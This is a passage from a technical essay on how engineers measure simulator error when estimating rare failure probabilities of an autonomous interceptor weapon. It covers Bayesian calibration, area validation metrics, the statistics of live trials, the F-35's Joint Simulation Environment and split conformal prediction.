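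Close agreement between a simple and a detailed simulator is no evidence against such an error, because both may share it. Engineers often build the simple one by simplifying the detailed one, and both will then contain the same evenly spread haze. Detailed simulators also disagree with one another. Sorokin and colleagues cite earlier work that ran driving scenarios in several of them to filter out failures that only one produced. This can expose a fault in one simulator, but not an omission they all share.

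## How is the error of the simulator itself measured?

An omission that all simulators share shows up only when engineers compare simulated results with tests of the real weapon. Statisticians mostly use this comparison to correct the simulator, while engineers who work with probability boxes use it to widen the range of estimated failure probabilities. Both must also predict how the weapon will behave in untested conditions.

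### Calibration with a discrepancy term

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published the best-known correction method in 2001. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, call it particularly influential. It splits each real observation into a sum:

$$z_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i,\theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

For the interceptor, $z_i$ is the margin recorded in live trial $i$, and $x_i$ is the set of conditions that engineers can control or measure, such as dust density. The simulator's output is $\eta(x_i,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the set of constants that they cannot measure directly, such as the signal lost per unit of dust. The scale factor $\rho$ is also unknown, and many later versions leave it out. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ changes from trial to trial and has to cover chance variation from light and clutter as well as measurement error.

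The remaining term, $\delta(x)$, is the model discrepancy. It depends only on the conditions, so a simulator that is 0.3 too optimistic at some dust density is 0.3 too optimistic in every trial at that density. Nobody knows the shape of this function, so Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process, the same device that serves as a surrogate. *Framework*, a page of teaching material on the method, describes the usual version, which has an average of zero. Its covariance between two conditions is, in the simplest case,

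$$c^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $c$ sets how large the discrepancy is likely to be and $\ell$ sets how quickly it can change as the conditions change.

To fit the model, analysts pick a candidate value of $\theta$, run the simulator under the conditions of each live trial and subtract its output from the observation. They then calculate how probable these differences are, given the Gaussian process and the noise. Bayes's rule combines this probability with the prior distribution, which describes their beliefs about $\theta$ before the trials. Repeating this for many candidates gives a joint distribution for $\theta$ and the discrepancy.

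If the simulator is slow, a surrogate replaces it. Kennedy and O'Hagan fitted the surrogate and the discrepancy jointly to simulated and real data. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* warns that the joint fit can pull the surrogate away from the simulator's output, and favours fitting the surrogate to simulator runs alone.

### Why the data cannot separate them

Suppose the interceptor's simulator calculates the mean margin as $5-\theta x$, where $\theta$ is a dust constant and $x$ is the dust density, which equals 1 on the test range. The engineers know only that $\theta$ lies between 1 and 2, so the simulated mean on the range lies between 3 and 4, as before. After a very large number of live trials, they find that the actual mean there is 3.2. A dust constant of 1.8 with no discrepancy explains this exactly, but so does a dust constant of 1.2 with a discrepancy of −0.6,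 perhaps because the real camera is blurrier than the simulated one.

Either explanation gives the right failure probability on the range, about 1 in 1,500. They differ once the dust is twice as thick:

| Explanation of the range data | Mean margin in double dust | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dust constant 1.8, no discrepancy | 1.4 | 8% |
| Dust constant 1.2, discrepancy −0.6 at every density | 2.0 | 2.3% |
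| Dust constant 1.2, discrepancy fading away from the tested density | 2.5 | 0.6% |

The last row gives the predictions of a Gaussian process with mean zero and $\ell = 0.5$. These return to the mean far from the data, so only 14% of the correction is left at double density.

More trials on the range would not help, because for any value of $\theta$ there is a discrepancy function that makes the sum match reality perfectly. How the difference is divided depends on the prior distributions. Suppose the engineers expected a dust constant of 1.5, give or take 0.3. The observed 3.2 is 0.3 below the 3.5 they expected. Bayes's rule attributes 90% of this shortfall to the dust constant if they also believed that the discrepancy was about 0.1 in size, but 8% if they believed it could easily be as large as 1. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026)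 notes that the prior for the discrepancy can remain influential however much data analysts collect.

Difficulty in separating the simulator's error from errors in its constants matters less when the only aim is to predict the weapon's behaviour in conditions like those of the trials. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that the method can give unreasonable values for the constants and still predict the real system fairly robustly. The trials can determine the sum of the simulator's output and its estimated error well, even when they can't determine each one separately.

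### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the problem with a machine so simple that they knew the right answer. It turns effort $x$ into work, and the simulator assumes that work is $\theta x$. The real machine loses some effort to friction, so its output is

$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1+0.05\,x}.$$

The true constant is 0.65, the machine's efficiency at very low effort. In O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a set of slides on the same example, these are the estimates of that constant when analysts ignore the discrepancy, with standard deviations in brackets:

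| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value is about 3 standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and more than 6 after 91. The estimate barely moves, but the analysts become surer of it. The best-fitting constant also depends on where they collected the data.

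The simulator also extrapolates poorly. Fitted to unlimited data on efforts up to 4, it predicts an output of 3.39 at an effort of 6, where the real output is 3.0. Using the true constant would make the error larger, since $0.65 \times 6$ is 3.9. The fitted constant is too low, which partly offsets the missing friction within the range of the data but offsets too little of it beyond that range.

O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Its temperature actually peaks at 12.2 degrees at time 2.24. When analysts fitted an imperfect simulator to 91 readings taken before time 1, it estimated a peak of 19.4 degrees (standard deviation 1.6) at time 5. With readings that covered the peak, the estimate was 11.9 degrees. This is still several standard deviations from the true value, but few people would mind an error of 3%.

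Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a Gaussian process with average zero to the simple machine. The distribution for the constant became much wider and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the data, were good and improved with more observations. At an effort of 6, the prediction was still acceptable, but extra observations between 0 and 4 did not improve it. Predictions got worse at higher efforts.

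They recovered the true constant only with a more realistic prior, which required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort and falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, as anyone who knows about friction would expect. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) cites their work as showing that the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand. O'Hagan adds that extrapolating also requires good prior knowledge of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, which he calls "seriously challenging".

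### Attempts at a repair

Statisticians have tried to separate the two terms by restricting them. Li and Xiong describe a method by Plumlee that keeps the discrepancy from having the same effect as a small change in the constants. Another, by Tuo and Wu, defines the right constants as those that bring the simulator closest to reality on average. That definition gives a unique answer, but the answer depends on the range of efforts. In the bottom row of the table, it is 0.605, 0.565 or 0.529 for the same machine, and never 0.65.

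Li and Xiong aim to estimate the physical value. Their method sets the average discrepancy over chosen regions of the conditions to values that the analysts supply, with zero as the default. They report accurate predictions for the heat stability of mirrors used in chip-making, at temperatures far above those in the data. The method's success depends on the supplied averages. For the interceptor, using the default would assume that the simulator is right on average over some range of dust densities, which is what the engineers are trying to find out.

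*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) suggests comparing several outputs or testing under several operating conditions. A trial of the interceptor in clean air would help, because the simulator predicts a margin of 5 there whatever the dust constant is. A measured margin of 4.4 would suggest a blurry camera and support a constant discrepancy of −0.6, though it could not rule out a discrepancy that grows further in thick dust.

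### The area between two curves

Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, prefer to measure the mismatch between a model and the data and carry it into the prediction as extra epistemic uncertainty. They object to adjusting the model's constants until it agrees with the data. Their framework starts with the nested calculation already described, which gives a probability box for the output, then adds one allowance for model discrepancy and another for numerical error.

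The allowance for discrepancy comes from the area validation metric. Engineers record the real system's output in $n$ trials and draw the results as a staircase $S_n(x)$, which rises by $1/n$ at each measurement. They run the simulator under the same conditions to get a distribution function $F(x)$. The metric is the area between the two:

$$d = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left|F(x)-S_n(x)\right|\,dx.$$

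The area between the two curves has the same units as the output. If the curves have the same shape and one lies 0.5 to the left of the other, the area is 0.5. In general, the area equals the average horizontal distance between the curves over probability levels from 0 to 1.

Engineers can calculate the area metric from a single measurement, without assuming a shape for either distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) gives a version for simulators too slow to produce a smooth curve, in which both distributions are step functions. If the simulator's output is a probability box, only the part of the measured step function outside the box counts, so a single live margin of 3.1 inside a wide box scores zero. Oberkampf and Ferson (2007), in *Model Validation under Both Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, stress that zero then means no evidence of disagreement,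 which is weaker than agreement.

To use the metric in a prediction, Roy and Oberkampf move both edges of the box outwards by $d$. The new edges are $\overline F(x+d)$ on the left and $\underline F(x-d)$ on the right. With a metric of 0.5, the interceptor's box runs from a normal curve centred on 2.5 to one centred on 4.5:

| | Lowest failure probability | Highest failure probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
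| Unknown mean only | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$ | 43 |
| With a metric of 0.5 added | $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | about 1,800 |

A mismatch of half a standard deviation would look small on a graph of the margins, but it widens the failure-probability range by a factor of more than 40. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) criticises the metric because it comes with no clear threshold for rejecting a model. The interceptor example shows that a general threshold would be hard to set, because the same mismatch hardly affects predictions of the typical margin but greatly affects predictions of failure.

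Part of the widening is unnecessary if the mismatch has a known direction. Suppose every live margin fell about 0.5 below its simulated counterpart. A correction in the style of Kennedy and O'Hagan would shift the interval for the mean down to between 2.5 and 3.5. The failure probability would lie between $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ and $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$, a 27-fold range. Roy and Oberkampf's range has the same highest failure probability but also includes means up to 4.5, which would be inconsistent with the trials.

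Roy and Oberkampf acknowledge that the metric also counts random measurement error as model error, because it spreads out the live results. Small samples enlarge the area too, because the stepped curve of live results never exactly matches the simulator's smooth one. Even for a perfect simulator of the interceptor with a known mean, the area would average about 0.5 with six live trials and 0.28 with twenty.

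### A wind tunnel beyond its tests

Roy and Oberkampf demonstrate the framework on a wind tunnel designed for eight times the speed of sound. The requirement is 95% confidence that air in the test section stays at 80 kelvin or above, because colder air may condense and damage the models inside. A single simulation gave a temperature of 85.3 kelvin.

The supply temperature varied randomly between runs, with a mean of 1,200 kelvin and a standard deviation of 40. That variation alone would take the test section below 80 kelvin about 3% of the time, which meets the requirement. The effective radius of the test section was fixed but unknown, between 0.13 and 0.14 metres. Running the simulation on three successively finer grids gave an allowance of 0.86 kelvin for numerical error.

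The area metric, computed from synthetic measurements at 7, 10 and 12 megapascals, came to 3.1, 2.89 and 2.8 kelvin. A straight line fitted to these values and extended to 20 megapascals, where the tunnel would run, gave 2.30 kelvin. A 95% prediction interval added 0.97, for a total of 3.27. With this and the numerical allowance added to both sides of the probability box, the probability of the temperature falling below 80 kelvin was somewhere between 0 and 25%, and the tunnel no longer met its requirement.

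The extrapolation is the least convincing step. The line slopes downwards, so its central estimate of the simulator's error is smaller at 20 megapascals than at any pressure with data. The prediction interval allows for scatter around a straight line, but not for the error following some other curve. At the three test pressures, the flow along the tunnel wall could safely be assumed smooth, while at 20 megapascals nobody knew whether it would be turbulent. If the simulator handles turbulence badly, the three comparisons would not have shown it. Oberkampf and Ferson had already called for better ways to extrapolate the metric.

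Roy and Oberkampf's framework includes an explicit allowance for model discrepancy, the error of the simulator itself. They say that in limited testing, this discrepancy dominated the total uncertainty even for relatively accurate models. Leaving it out because it is hard to estimate amounts to assuming it is zero.

### Does an average mismatch bound the tail?

A more basic problem is that moving the edge of the box by $d$ may not cover the simulator's error for rare failures. The move assumes that the mismatch is at most $d$ at every probability level, but the area metric averages the mismatch over all engagements. Engagements that make up a thousandth of the total contribute only a thousandth of their error to the area.

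Suppose the simulated margin is normal with mean 3.5 and standard deviation 1. The real weapon behaves identically in 99% of engagements, but in the other 1% the sun is behind the dust and the margin is 5 lower. The area between the two cumulative distribution curves is $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$, so the agreement looks excellent. Shifting the simulated curve by 0.05 to allow for this error raises its failure probability from $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2.8 \times 10^{-4}$, which is supposed to be an upper bound. The real failure probability is about $9.6 \times 10^{-3}$, roughly 34 times higher.

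Suppose the simulated margin has mean 3, the unfavourable end of the interceptor's interval, the metric is exactly 0.5, and the real distribution can have any shape. The failure probability is highest when the engagements with the lowest positive margins are each moved just below zero until the total movement reaches 0.5. In that case 28% of engagements fail, compared with 0.62% for the widened box. The lowest possible failure probability is zero, because moving the few simulated failures just above zero uses very little of the 0.5.

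So a metric of 0.5 guarantees only that the failure probability is between 0 and 28%. The narrower range of $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6.2 \times 10^{-3}$ also assumes that the simulator's error is nearly the same in the tail as in the middle. Physics sometimes supports this assumption. For example, a camera that loses a fixed share of contrast might lower every margin by a similar amount. But the assumption needs separate justification, because a good match on ordinary engagements doesn't show that the error is similar in the tail.

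Kennedy and O'Hagan's method has the same problem. Its discrepancy term varies with the measured conditions, which improves on a single average only if the analysts have included the condition that causes the failures. If sun angle is not among the inputs, the 1% of bad engagements goes into the noise term, which the standard method assumes is normal. A normal distribution can't represent a small separate cluster of failures.

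### Rendered images and learned perception

In simulations of a nozzle or a wind tunnel, the discrepancy comes from the flow equations. An autonomous weapon's simulator renders an image, which a neural network turns into a margin. The simulated dust, glare and camera can all be slightly wrong, and it is hard to predict how the network will respond to those errors.

How closely rendered images resemble real ones is a poor guide to how much the simulator shifts a classifier's margin. In a simple classifier, the margin might be the sum of a million pixel values, each multiplied by a positive or negative weight of the same size. If the renderer gets every pixel slightly wrong at random, the errors mostly cancel, and the margin typically shifts by about 1,000 times the effect of one pixel's error. If the errors line up with the signs of the weights, the margin shifts by a million times that effect.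 Two renderers with the same average pixel error could therefore shift the margin by amounts that differ by a factor of 1,000. Real networks are more complicated, but a renderer's errors tend to be systematic, such as edges that are always too sharp, and those do not cancel as random errors do.

Measuring the discrepancy at the margin makes more sense, because failure is defined there. Engineers can fly the drone on a range, record the position, light and dust in each engagement, rebuild the scene in the simulator, and run the same classification software on the real and rendered images. This gives a real and a simulated margin for each engagement. These pairs are more informative than the two margin distributions, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

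For example, suppose half the trials take place in glare and half in dust. The simulator gives a mean margin of 3 in glare and 4 in dust, while the real weapon's mean margin is 4 in glare and 3 in dust. The two overall distributions are identical, so the area metric is zero. If the weapon is deployed somewhere with dust and no glare, the simulator predicts a failure probability of $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, but the real probability is $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$. Comparing each simulated trial with its matching real trial would have shown an error of one unit in every engagement.

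When the margin is unavailable and there are only pass/fail results, the area metric is just the difference between two failure rates. If the simulator predicts 2.3 failures in 10,000 engagements and a short series of live trials has none, the metric is 0.00023, which provides almost no information about the simulator's accuracy.

Calibrating such a simulator with Kennedy and O'Hagan's method requires describing each scene by a few numbers, such as dust density, distance and sun angle, because fitting a Gaussian process over a million pixels is infeasible. Everything else about the scene is treated as noise, including any unrecorded features the network responds to. The fitted discrepancy also applies to only one version of the network, since after retraining the same rendering errors may shift the margin in the opposite direction. If the engineers trained the network partly on rendered images,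 it has probably learned some of the renderer's peculiarities, which would make simulated margins too favourable.

Roy and Oberkampf concede that their framework does not cover cases where the data come mostly from distantly related systems, or where engineers measured a different output from the one that matters. Both are likely for an autonomous weapon, because the failure of interest is an attack on an object that is not a valid target, such as a civilian aircraft, and trials will usually use stand-ins for such objects.

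Engineers can aim their live trials at conditions where the simulator predicts low margins, and compare the simulated and live results there. This tests the tail much better than trials in typical conditions, and it could justify a limit on the discrepancy for, say, thick dust at long distance. But these trials would miss a sun angle at which the simulator wrongly predicts a comfortable margin. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan could expect a certain shape of discrepancy where they had no data, because they knew how friction behaves. Engineers have no comparable law for how a neural network responds to an unfamiliar image.

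## What can a handful of live trials settle?

If the interceptor flies ten live trials without attacking an invalid target, the engineers can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above about 26%. A weapon with failure probability $p$ passes all ten trials with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, which is below 5% only when $p$ is above that value. To lower the bound to $1.35 \times 10^{-3}$, the top of the interceptor's range, they would need about 2,200 trials without a failure.

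Testers learn far more if they record the margin in each trial than if they record only whether it passed. Suppose ten margins average 3.5. Since individual margins have a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 2.88 to 4.12. The failure probability then lies between $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2.0 \times 10^{-3}$. This upper limit is 1/130 of the limit from ten passes recorded without margins.

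A pass says only that the margin was above zero, which is true of nearly every engagement whether the mean is 3 or 4. For a normal margin with standard deviation 1, the information about the mean in one pass-or-fail result, as a share of that in one measured margin, is

$$\frac{\varphi(\mu)^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $\varphi(\mu)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $\mu$. At a mean of 3.5 this share is 0.0033, so one measured margin is worth about 305 passes or failures. It is worth about 70 at a mean of 3 and about 1,800 at a mean of 4, so recording margins helps most when the weapon is safest.

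Even so, the interval from 2.88 to 4.12 is wider than the engineers' original one, from 3 to 4, and they would need 16 trials to get one as narrow. Ten trials could still contradict the original interval. If the average margin were 2, the interval for the mean would run from 1.38 to 2.62, and the engineers would have to conclude that something in their simulator or their dust data was badly wrong.

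Werner (2023), then chief scientist at the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes in *Towards an Enterprise All-Domain M&S Environment for T&E* how to carry this kind of interval into a simulation. Werner cites a missile case study that treats sampling error in the live data as a systematic uncertainty in the simulator. For the interceptor, the outer loop of a nested Monte Carlo calculation would run over means from 2.88 to 4.12. The resulting range is only as reliable as the confidence interval behind it, which misses the true mean one time in twenty.

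### What the measured margins assume

Ten margins with a mean of 3.5 typically fall between about 2 and 5, so none of them is close to failure. The calculation therefore depends on assuming that the normal curve continues down to zero.

Student's t-distribution is a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal, and its tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. If the margins follow this curve with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation of 1, the failure probabilities look quite different:

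| Shape of the distribution | Failure probability if the mean is 4.12 | If the mean is 2.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.000019 | 0.0020 |
| Student's t, four degrees of freedom | 0.0022 | 0.0076 |

The best case under the heavier tail is slightly worse than the worst case under the normal curve.

Ten trials cannot show which curve is right. A margin more than three standard deviations below the mean would be a hint, but the chance of seeing one in ten trials is 1.3% under the normal curve and 6.4% under the heavier-tailed one. If the heavier-tailed curve is right, ten margins would shift the odds in its favour by a factor of about 2.3 on (geometric) average, and a factor of 20 would take about 36 margins. That estimate applies only to these two curves, which differ in the middle as well as in the tail. If a weapon behaves normally except at a sun angle that occurs in 1% of engagements, there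 is a 90% chance that ten trials will not include that angle.

The interceptor example also assumes that the standard deviation is known, but in practice engineers would probably have to estimate it from the same trials. If ten margins have a measured standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.69 to 1.83. Even if the mean were exactly 3.5, that interval would correspond to failure probabilities from $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.028.

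With about 385 trials, the engineers could estimate the mean to within 0.1, which under the normal curve would narrow the failure probability to between $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ and $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$. But the lowest of 385 normal margins would typically be about 0.6, and there is a 91% chance that none would be below zero. The engineers would still be guessing at the part of the tail below the lowest margin they observed.

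The figure of 385 also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tenth of the margin's variance comes from something that stays the same throughout a test campaign, such as the type of dust on the range or the camera on the only available drone. Then 385 trials in a single campaign would estimate the mean no more precisely than ten independent trials. Ten trials, each at a different site with a different drone, would estimate it about as well and cost much less.

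### How many trials expose a wrong simulator?

Engineers also use live trials to decide whether to trust the simulator. The usual procedure, explained in the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025), is a hypothesis test. The engineers assume that simulated and live results do not differ, and reject that assumption only if the data contradict it strongly enough.

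This has an awkward consequence, which is that the fewer trials engineers fly, the more easily a bad simulator passes. Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. If the interceptor's simulator gives a mean margin of 3.5 and the real mean is lower, a standard test at the 5% level has the following power:

| Simulator too optimistic by | True failure probability | Chance that ten trials reveal it | Trials needed for an 80% chance |
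|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00048 | 10% | 197 |
| 0.5 | 0.00135 | 35% | 32 |
| 1 | 0.0062 | 89% | 8 |

Ten live trials would probably reveal an error that makes the weapon 27 times more dangerous than the simulator predicts. If the error makes it six times more dangerous, ten trials would miss it about two-thirds of the time.

The Department of Defense recommends calculating a test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, before the trials. Testers decide on the smallest difference that matters in operation, $\delta$, and estimate the natural scatter, $\sigma$. In the department's example, a new missile counts as an improvement only if it lands at least 5 metres closer to the target on average, and single shots scatter by 10 metres, so $\delta/\sigma$ is 0.5. Testers would have to fire about 63 each of the old and new missiles to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.

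The department also warns testers not to confuse statistical with practical significance, because a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant. That is good advice for miss distances, but small shifts matter for rare failures, as they did with surrogates. A shift of 0.2 in the interceptor's margin doubles the number of wrongful attacks, so engineers setting $\delta$ for such a weapon should work backwards from the failure probability they can accept.

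The guidebook procedure guards against passing a simulator just because there are too few data to show its errors. Testers set acceptability criteria, the largest differences they will tolerate between simulated and live results. They estimate both the difference and the uncertainty of each measure. If the uncertainty exceeds the criterion, experts judge whether that matters for the intended use. With ten trials, the uncertainty in the interceptor's mean is ±0.62, which would exceed any criterion tight enough to be useful, so the decision would fall to the experts.

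### Spending scarce trials

Since trials are scarce, engineers should choose carefully what each one tests. In a designed experiment, they change several conditions at once according to a plan, so that every trial provides evidence about every condition. For the interceptor, they might fly eight trials covering every combination of thin or thick dust, high or low sun, and short or long distance. To find the effect of dust, they compare the four trials in thick dust with the four in thin dust, and they can reuse the same eight trials for sun and distance. Changing one condition at a time from a common starting point would take 16 trials for the same precision, and it would not reveal that, say, a low sun does harm only in thick dust.

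The Department of Defense illustrates the saving with a system that protects helicopters by aiming a laser at incoming missiles. Testers want to know how its performance depends on range, altitude, ozone, the target and the type of threat. The department counts 162 possible combinations, though the settings it lists give only 48, and calculates that about 34 runs give 80% power to detect the effect of each condition and each pair of conditions. It assumes effects twice as large as the noise, which for the interceptor would mean a condition that moves the mean margin by two units. Detecting an effect of half a unit would take about 16 times as many runs, or more than 500.

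The simulator can help engineers choose the trials. The department suggests first running it across the full range of conditions, fitting a surrogate, and putting more live trials where the simulated results change most. It also wants live trials to match simulated conditions as closely as is feasible, which makes errors in opposite directions easier to see. If engineers also recreate each trial individually in the simulator, they remove some of the chance variation from the comparison. Some trials should still go to conditions chosen without the simulator's help, in case it wrongly shows that a factor such as sun angle has no effect.

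*M&S for Test and Evaluation*, a guidance document from the Pentagon office DOT&E, lists common mistakes in validating simulators. These include relying only on data from the "heart-of-the-envelope", the middle of the weapon's operating range, and averaging results across conditions instead of stating where the simulator is valid. If an interceptor does better than simulated in glare and worse in dust, the errors can cancel in the average and make the simulator look accurate.

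Engineers can also test components separately. The dust-chamber experiment narrowed the estimate of the interceptor's mean to between 3.4 and 3.6, the same precision as 385 flights. This equivalence holds only if the simulator correctly converts signal loss into margin, so the engineers still need some flights of the complete drone. The DOT&E guidance likewise gives higher priority to showing that the assembled model represents the real system than to validating every part.

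Werner argues that engineers can credibly assess a system in untested conditions if they combine limited live data with firmly established physical laws. NASA, for example, tests small aircraft models in a wind tunnel and scales the results to full size with a flow simulation that it keeps checking against tunnel data. The US nuclear weapons programme has relied since the 1990s on simulations checked against laboratory experiments and records of old underground tests, because it no longer explodes weapons.

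These precedents are strong for the aspects of the interceptor that follow known physics, such as the loss of light in dust, but much weaker for its classifier. Werner concedes that the models may prove wrong however carefully engineers check them, and that data from real combat may reveal the errors.

Trials that engineers used to adjust a simulator cannot also show that it is accurate. If they adjust a single constant until the simulated mean matches the average of ten live margins, the two will agree however wrong the simulator is. The problem gets worse with more constants. If engineers fit five constants to ten margins, and the simulator's output is linear in those constants, the remaining squared mismatch averages half the true chance variance. On new trials in the same conditions, it averages one and a half times the true variance, three times as much.

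It is therefore best to keep some trials out of the fitting and fly them in different conditions. The three explanations of the interceptor's range data discussed under calibration above agreed at the tested dust density, but predicted mean margins of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.5 in dust twice as thick. Seven trials in the thicker dust would give an 80% chance of distinguishing the explanation that predicts 1.4 from the one that predicts 2.5. It would take 22 trials to have the same chance of distinguishing it from the one that predicts 2.0.

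### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

Before the Pentagon decided on full-rate production of the F-35, a crewed American fighter aircraft, its operational testing office (DOT&E) needed to know how the aircraft would perform against dense, modern air defences and enemy aircraft. No test range could provide these, so the F-35 programme had to complete 64 test missions in a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment. Schmidt (2024) told a congressional subcommittee that the rest of the evaluation included 89 open-air missions and 75 live weapon events. About 42% of the missions therefore took place in the simulator.

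The simulator has cockpits for friendly and enemy pilots, models of the threats, and "F-35 In-A-Box", a digital model supplied by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter in its annual report for 2021, describes the project's delays. A government team took over the work from Lockheed Martin in 2015 and expected to finish in 2017, but it had underestimated the effort, and the completion date slipped by nearly a year every year. In May 2021, three outside research institutes concluded that the project needed more money, more staff and stronger support.

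To validate the simulator, the team compared its output with F-35 flight-test data, first for individual components and then for the whole system. According to DOT&E's 2022 chapter on the F-35, by October of that year accrediting officials considered 74% of the component validation packages likely to pass. The team was then turning to the system-level checks, which test whether the models interact correctly. DOT&E predicted that these checks would uncover new faults.

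The F-35's simulator trials slipped again. According to DOT&E's 2023 chapter, the programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, eight years after the government team took over. It still had 65 known deficiencies, including some in the aircraft model, the simulated battlespace and the threat models. DOT&E reviewed the workarounds and judged that the testing would be adequate. The test team flew 11 missions defending against aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles, and 31 that combined attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences. The team finished on 21 September, according to Breaking Defense (2023), by which time the programme had produced more than 900 aircraft.

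DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* credits the simulator with making adequate testing of the F-35 possible, because it let testers run realistic scenarios with many threats that they could not have staged in the open air. The detailed results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the simulator matched the flight tests or how much the 65 deficiencies mattered.

The scenarios that most needed a simulator were also the hardest to validate. Flight tests can show whether the simulated F-35 flies and senses like the real one, and ranges can imitate some enemy radars, but neither can show whether a simulated battle against dozens of modern threats is right, because nobody has flown a real one. The DOT&E guidance names the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency as the final validation authority for threat models on major programmes, so part of the evidence is intelligence about foreign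 weapons. The Department of Defense guidebook uses the unknown performance of a foreign weapon as its example of knowledge uncertainty, its term for epistemic uncertainty. The department notes that repeating trials cannot reduce this kind of uncertainty.

Sixty-four missions were also too few to measure the rate of a rare failure. They can show roughly how often the aircraft succeeds, with a standard error of 5 percentage points if the true success rate is 80%. An autonomous weapon can be simulated without human pilots, so engineers could run millions of engagements, but they would still need live data to validate the simulator.

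Live data were hard to get even for the F-35. The Project On Government Oversight's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* reports that a shortage of flyable aircraft invalidated some open-air tests, and testers sometimes had to redesign and refly them. Schmidt said that data from the instruments that track mock battles on the ranges were essential to validating the simulator, and asked for the instruments on more aircraft.

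The accreditation also covered only one version of the aircraft, whose software keeps changing. The simulated F-35 ran software equivalent to version 30R02, although the programme had released version 30R07 to the fleet in May 2022, 16 months before the trials. The simulator has to be validated and accredited again before it can be used to test the later 30R08. DOT&E's 2024 chapter gave a target of fiscal year 2026 for that accreditation. A year later, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* gave early fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Beyond a release due in 2026, the programme had ordered only one more version of the digital aircraft, and DOT&E called this unacceptable.

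Updates would probably make old trial data less useful for an autonomous weapon than for an aircraft. When engineers change the software in an aircraft's radar, much of the aircraft's behaviour stays the same, so old flight data remain partly relevant. After retraining a weapon's classifier, they cannot assume that the results of last year's ten trials still apply.

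## Can statistical guarantees carry a bound from simulation to the real world?

Engineers can fly only a few live trials of each software version, but they can simulate as many engagements as they like. Several statistical methods combine the two kinds of data into a bound that holds with a stated probability, without assuming that the margin is normally distributed. For some of these methods, the bound holds no matter how inaccurate the simulator is.

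### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction limits the error of a prediction rule by measuring how wrong the rule was on earlier cases. In the split version, engineers build the rule with one part of their data and measure its errors on the rest. For the interceptor, the rule could be the simulator:

1. Tune the simulator on one set of live trials, then freeze it.
2. Fly $n$ new live trials, called calibration trials, and recreate each one in the simulator. A trial's score is the simulated margin minus the live one, so a high score means the simulator was too optimistic.
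3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. Call it $q$.
4. Simulate the next engagement and subtract $q$ from its margin. The real margin will be at least that large with probability $1-\alpha$ or more.

With 19 calibration trials and an error rate of 5%, $k$ is 19, so $q$ is the largest score. If the simulator's largest overestimate was 1.2 and it predicts a margin of 3.5 for the next engagement, the engineers can claim a real margin of at least 2.3. The chance that this claim is wrong is at most one in twenty, because each of the 20 scores, including the next one, is equally likely to be the largest.

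This reasoning requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the trials would not change the probability of the results. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) describes it as a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. The interceptor's trials are exchangeable even though they all share one unknown mean, as long as the engagements in the field share it too.

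Step 3 works only if $k$ is no larger than $n$, which requires

$$n \ge \frac1\alpha - 1.$$

Guaranteeing an error rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires at least 999 live calibration trials, and ten trials can guarantee no rate below 1 in 11. Guaranteeing a rate as low as the interceptor's failure probability would require 740 trials for the highest probability in its range and about 31,600 for the lowest.

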